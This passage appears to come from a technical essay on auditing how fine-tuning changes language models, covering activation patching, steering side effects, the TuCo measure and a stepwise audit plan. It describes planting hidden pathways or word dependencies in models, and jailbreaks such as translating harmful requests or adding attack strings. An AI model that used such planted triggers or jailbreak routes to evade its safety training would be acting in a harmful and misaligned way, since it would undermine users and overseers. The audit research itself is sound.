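$$\widetilde{M}_{\text{base}}^{(c)}(x) = M_{\text{base}}\big(x \mid do(z_c \leftarrow z_c(x \mid M_{\text{sft}}))\big).$$

The base model runs on prompt $x$, with the activation $z_c$ of one component replaced by its value in the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. As in the medical-advice experiment, a successful patch shows that the activations carry some of the difference between the models, but not where that difference began or which prompt word was responsible. Patching only at the position of "stress" would come closer to testing that word, although later positions may already contain information from it.

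In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched whole layers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base version. For 80 pairs of responses, Chaudhury measured the log-probability of the response people preferred minus that of the one they rejected. Patching the middle layers raised this difference most, while patching early and late layers had little effect. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated in the middle of the network.

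The weak effect of the late layers is puzzling. If a patch replaces everything a late layer passes on, the output should be almost the same as the tuned model's. A much larger effect from a middle layer would then mean that the patch changed the output more than tuning did. A mismatch between one model's early layers and the other's late ones could cause this. Comparing the patched model's output with those of both original models would show whether this happened.

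Patching can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside. An unnatural state like this is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the patch can then produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. In one of the larger models that Ciaperoni and colleagues tested, patching the layer that differed most between versions produced several garbled responses, so they chose another layer.

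In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Checking whether an altered activation was close to natural ones didn't help identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the altered activations that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural ones than those that succeeded without one.

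Interventions that used training to search for an effective direction were the riskiest. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of these interventions' successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including full patches, relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The low rate is encouraging, but the check missed nearly all the planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range. Liu and Chen also took their patches from other prompts in the same model, and activations from a different version of the model might be less natural.

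### What steering adds

If subtracting a direction from the activations reverses the behaviour that training introduced, the auditor has found a way to control that behaviour. But the model may have produced it through a different mechanism, since many directions can change an output in the same way.

Steering often changes behaviours other than the intended one. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered models, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. According to *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering models to refuse less also made them more sycophantic. A steered medical model might therefore stop giving harmful advice only because it no longer answers the question coherently.

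*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures these effects for three models. The researchers first found how strongly they could steer each behaviour without degrading the text, then measured how every other behaviour changed. They kept a direction only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to change. An auditor can run a smaller version by scoring a few behaviours that should stay the same, along with the fluency of the text.

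### Ten requirements for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten requirements for an explanation of how training changed a model, in four groups. In plain words, they are:

| Group | Requirement | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Measure both versions in the same way | Attribution comparison alone |
| Comparability | Locate the change within the model | Internal access |
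| Comparability | Separate differences that accompany the new behaviour from those that don't | Attribution comparison and behavioural measurements |
| Validity | Get the same result with reworded prompts and repeated training | Attribution comparison for rewording, extra models for repeated training |
| Validity | Separate the effect of this training from that of any training | Placebo model |
| Actionability | Test the explanation by intervention | Prompt edits for words, internal access for components |
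| Actionability | Find a way to correct the behaviour with little other damage | Internal access, or outside controls such as system prompts |
| Monitoring | Find when the change appeared during training | Intermediate checkpoints |
| Monitoring | Trace each claim to its data, prompts and settings | Developer's training records |
| Monitoring | State claims clearly and separate correlation from causation | Careful reporting |

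Comparing input attributions alone can meet only a few of these requirements. Ciaperoni and colleagues say their headache comparison meets the third, but they don't show that the score for "mild" stayed the same on prompts where the two models behaved alike. Their sample audit doesn't establish when the change happened, because they did not analyse intermediate checkpoints.

They also argue that behavioural tests are not enough, even though someone who has measured a fall in urgent-care advice can refuse to release the model without knowing which words or layers were involved. They say that such tests describe a change without explaining it, and that new regulations call for evidence about causes. A model could pass every test and then fail after a minor update, they argue, and developers who don't know the cause of a problem have to fix it by trial and error.

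The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. Blocking a release may not require an explanation, and the edit test is itself a behavioural test. Their experiments also don't test whether explanations predict failures after later updates. Attribution is most clearly useful for deciding what to test. An auditor can edit every word of a ten-word prompt directly, but trying five replacements for each word in a 2,000-word prompt takes 10,000 runs per model. A gradient method can rank all 2,000 words with one backward pass per model. That saves work only if the important words rank near the top, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results cast doubt on that for some methods.

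### Measuring fine-tuning inside one run

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) instead measure how much fine-tuning contributes as the fine-tuned model processes a prompt. Their method, *TuCo* (Tuning Contribution), doesn't require subtracting one explanation from another.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running hidden state, $x_l$. Let $g_A^l$ and $g_B^l$ be the outputs of layer $l$ in the earlier and later models. The later model's next state is then exactly

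$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \underbrace{g_A^l(x_l)}_{\text{pre-training part}} + \underbrace{g_B^l(x_l) - g_A^l(x_l)}_{\text{fine-tuning part}}.$$

Both layers receive the same hidden state, taken from the later model. If the two models ran separately, a difference in an early layer would change what every later layer received. At the last token of the prompt, let $P$ be the sum of the pre-training parts over all layers and $F$ the sum of the fine-tuning parts. The measure is

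$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\|F\|_1}{\|P\|_1 + \|F\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If these sizes are 8 for $P$ and 2 for $F$, TuCo is 0.2. It takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

Nuti and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuning part matters for behaviour by multiplying it by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 in every layer. Raising it by 25% in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Choosing the best factor for each subject in a multiple-choice knowledge test improved average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7%.

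TuCo was also higher on chat prompts than on web text, as one would expect. A random chat prompt scored above a random piece of web text at least 89% of the time in eight of nine models, but only 63% of the time in the ninth. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, generally lowered TuCo. Translating harmful requests from English into Swahili or Malayalam lowered it in all six safety-trained models, but translating them from Japanese into those languages usually raised it in Gemma 7B.

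Successful jailbreaks tended to have lower TuCo than unsuccessful ones. Given one of each, TuCo ranked them correctly 83–94% of the time in four of six models, 66% in a fifth and 51% in the sixth, which had hardly any successful jailbreaks. The attack text itself may explain some of this difference. In Llama 2 7B, harmful requests almost never succeeded without an added attack string, so a measure that only detected the string would also have seemed to predict success.

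TuCo gives one number for the whole prompt. It doesn't show which word mattered or whether fine-tuning made the response better or worse. Equal and opposite fine-tuning parts in two layers cancel in $F$. Because any fine-tuning affects the number, linking it to particular data would require a placebo. An auditor could use TuCo to choose prompts where fine-tuning had an unusually large or small effect, then use attribution and edits to investigate the words.

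### An order for the audit

Each step of an audit supports a stronger claim than the one before.

1. **Fix the target.** Choose the prompts, their format and the exact output to explain before computing any scores, and record that output for both models. The auditor may report how much the output changed, but nothing yet about why.

2. **Try several baselines and methods.** Include methods that fail in different cases, and first check that each responds to the model's weights. Record both models' outputs at each baseline. The auditor may now report which words' scores changed and whether the methods agree, and should call these words candidates.

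3. **Estimate the noise floor.** Repeat any random calculations, reword the prompts and, if possible, compare models trained with new seeds and on placebo data. If a change clearly exceeds all of these, the auditor may report that the suspect training is associated with a change in that word's score. Without the extra models, the claim covers only the two saved versions.

4. **Plant a known change.** Train copies of the earlier model to depend on a chosen word, such as by reassuring users only when they mention stress. Use edits to confirm that the copies learned this. Then have someone who doesn't know the word run steps 1 to 3 on these copies and on placebo copies. If the audit finds the word in 14 of 20 planted copies, its detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. With only five copies, four detections would give an interval from 28% to over 99%. The auditor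 may report the detection rate for changes of this kind and strength, along with the false alarms on the placebo copies. If the real audit then finds nothing, readers can judge how much that means.

5. **Test by intervention.** Edit the candidate words in both models, and in the placebo model if there is one. If a word passes, the auditor may report that the later model's output depends on it more than the earlier model's does, for the prompts and replacements tested. A difference from the placebo as well supports a claim about the training data. With internal access, patching may show which activations carry the change, and steering may show a way to reverse it. If every candidate fails, the auditor should report that the scores changed but that the edits found no change in what the model relies on.
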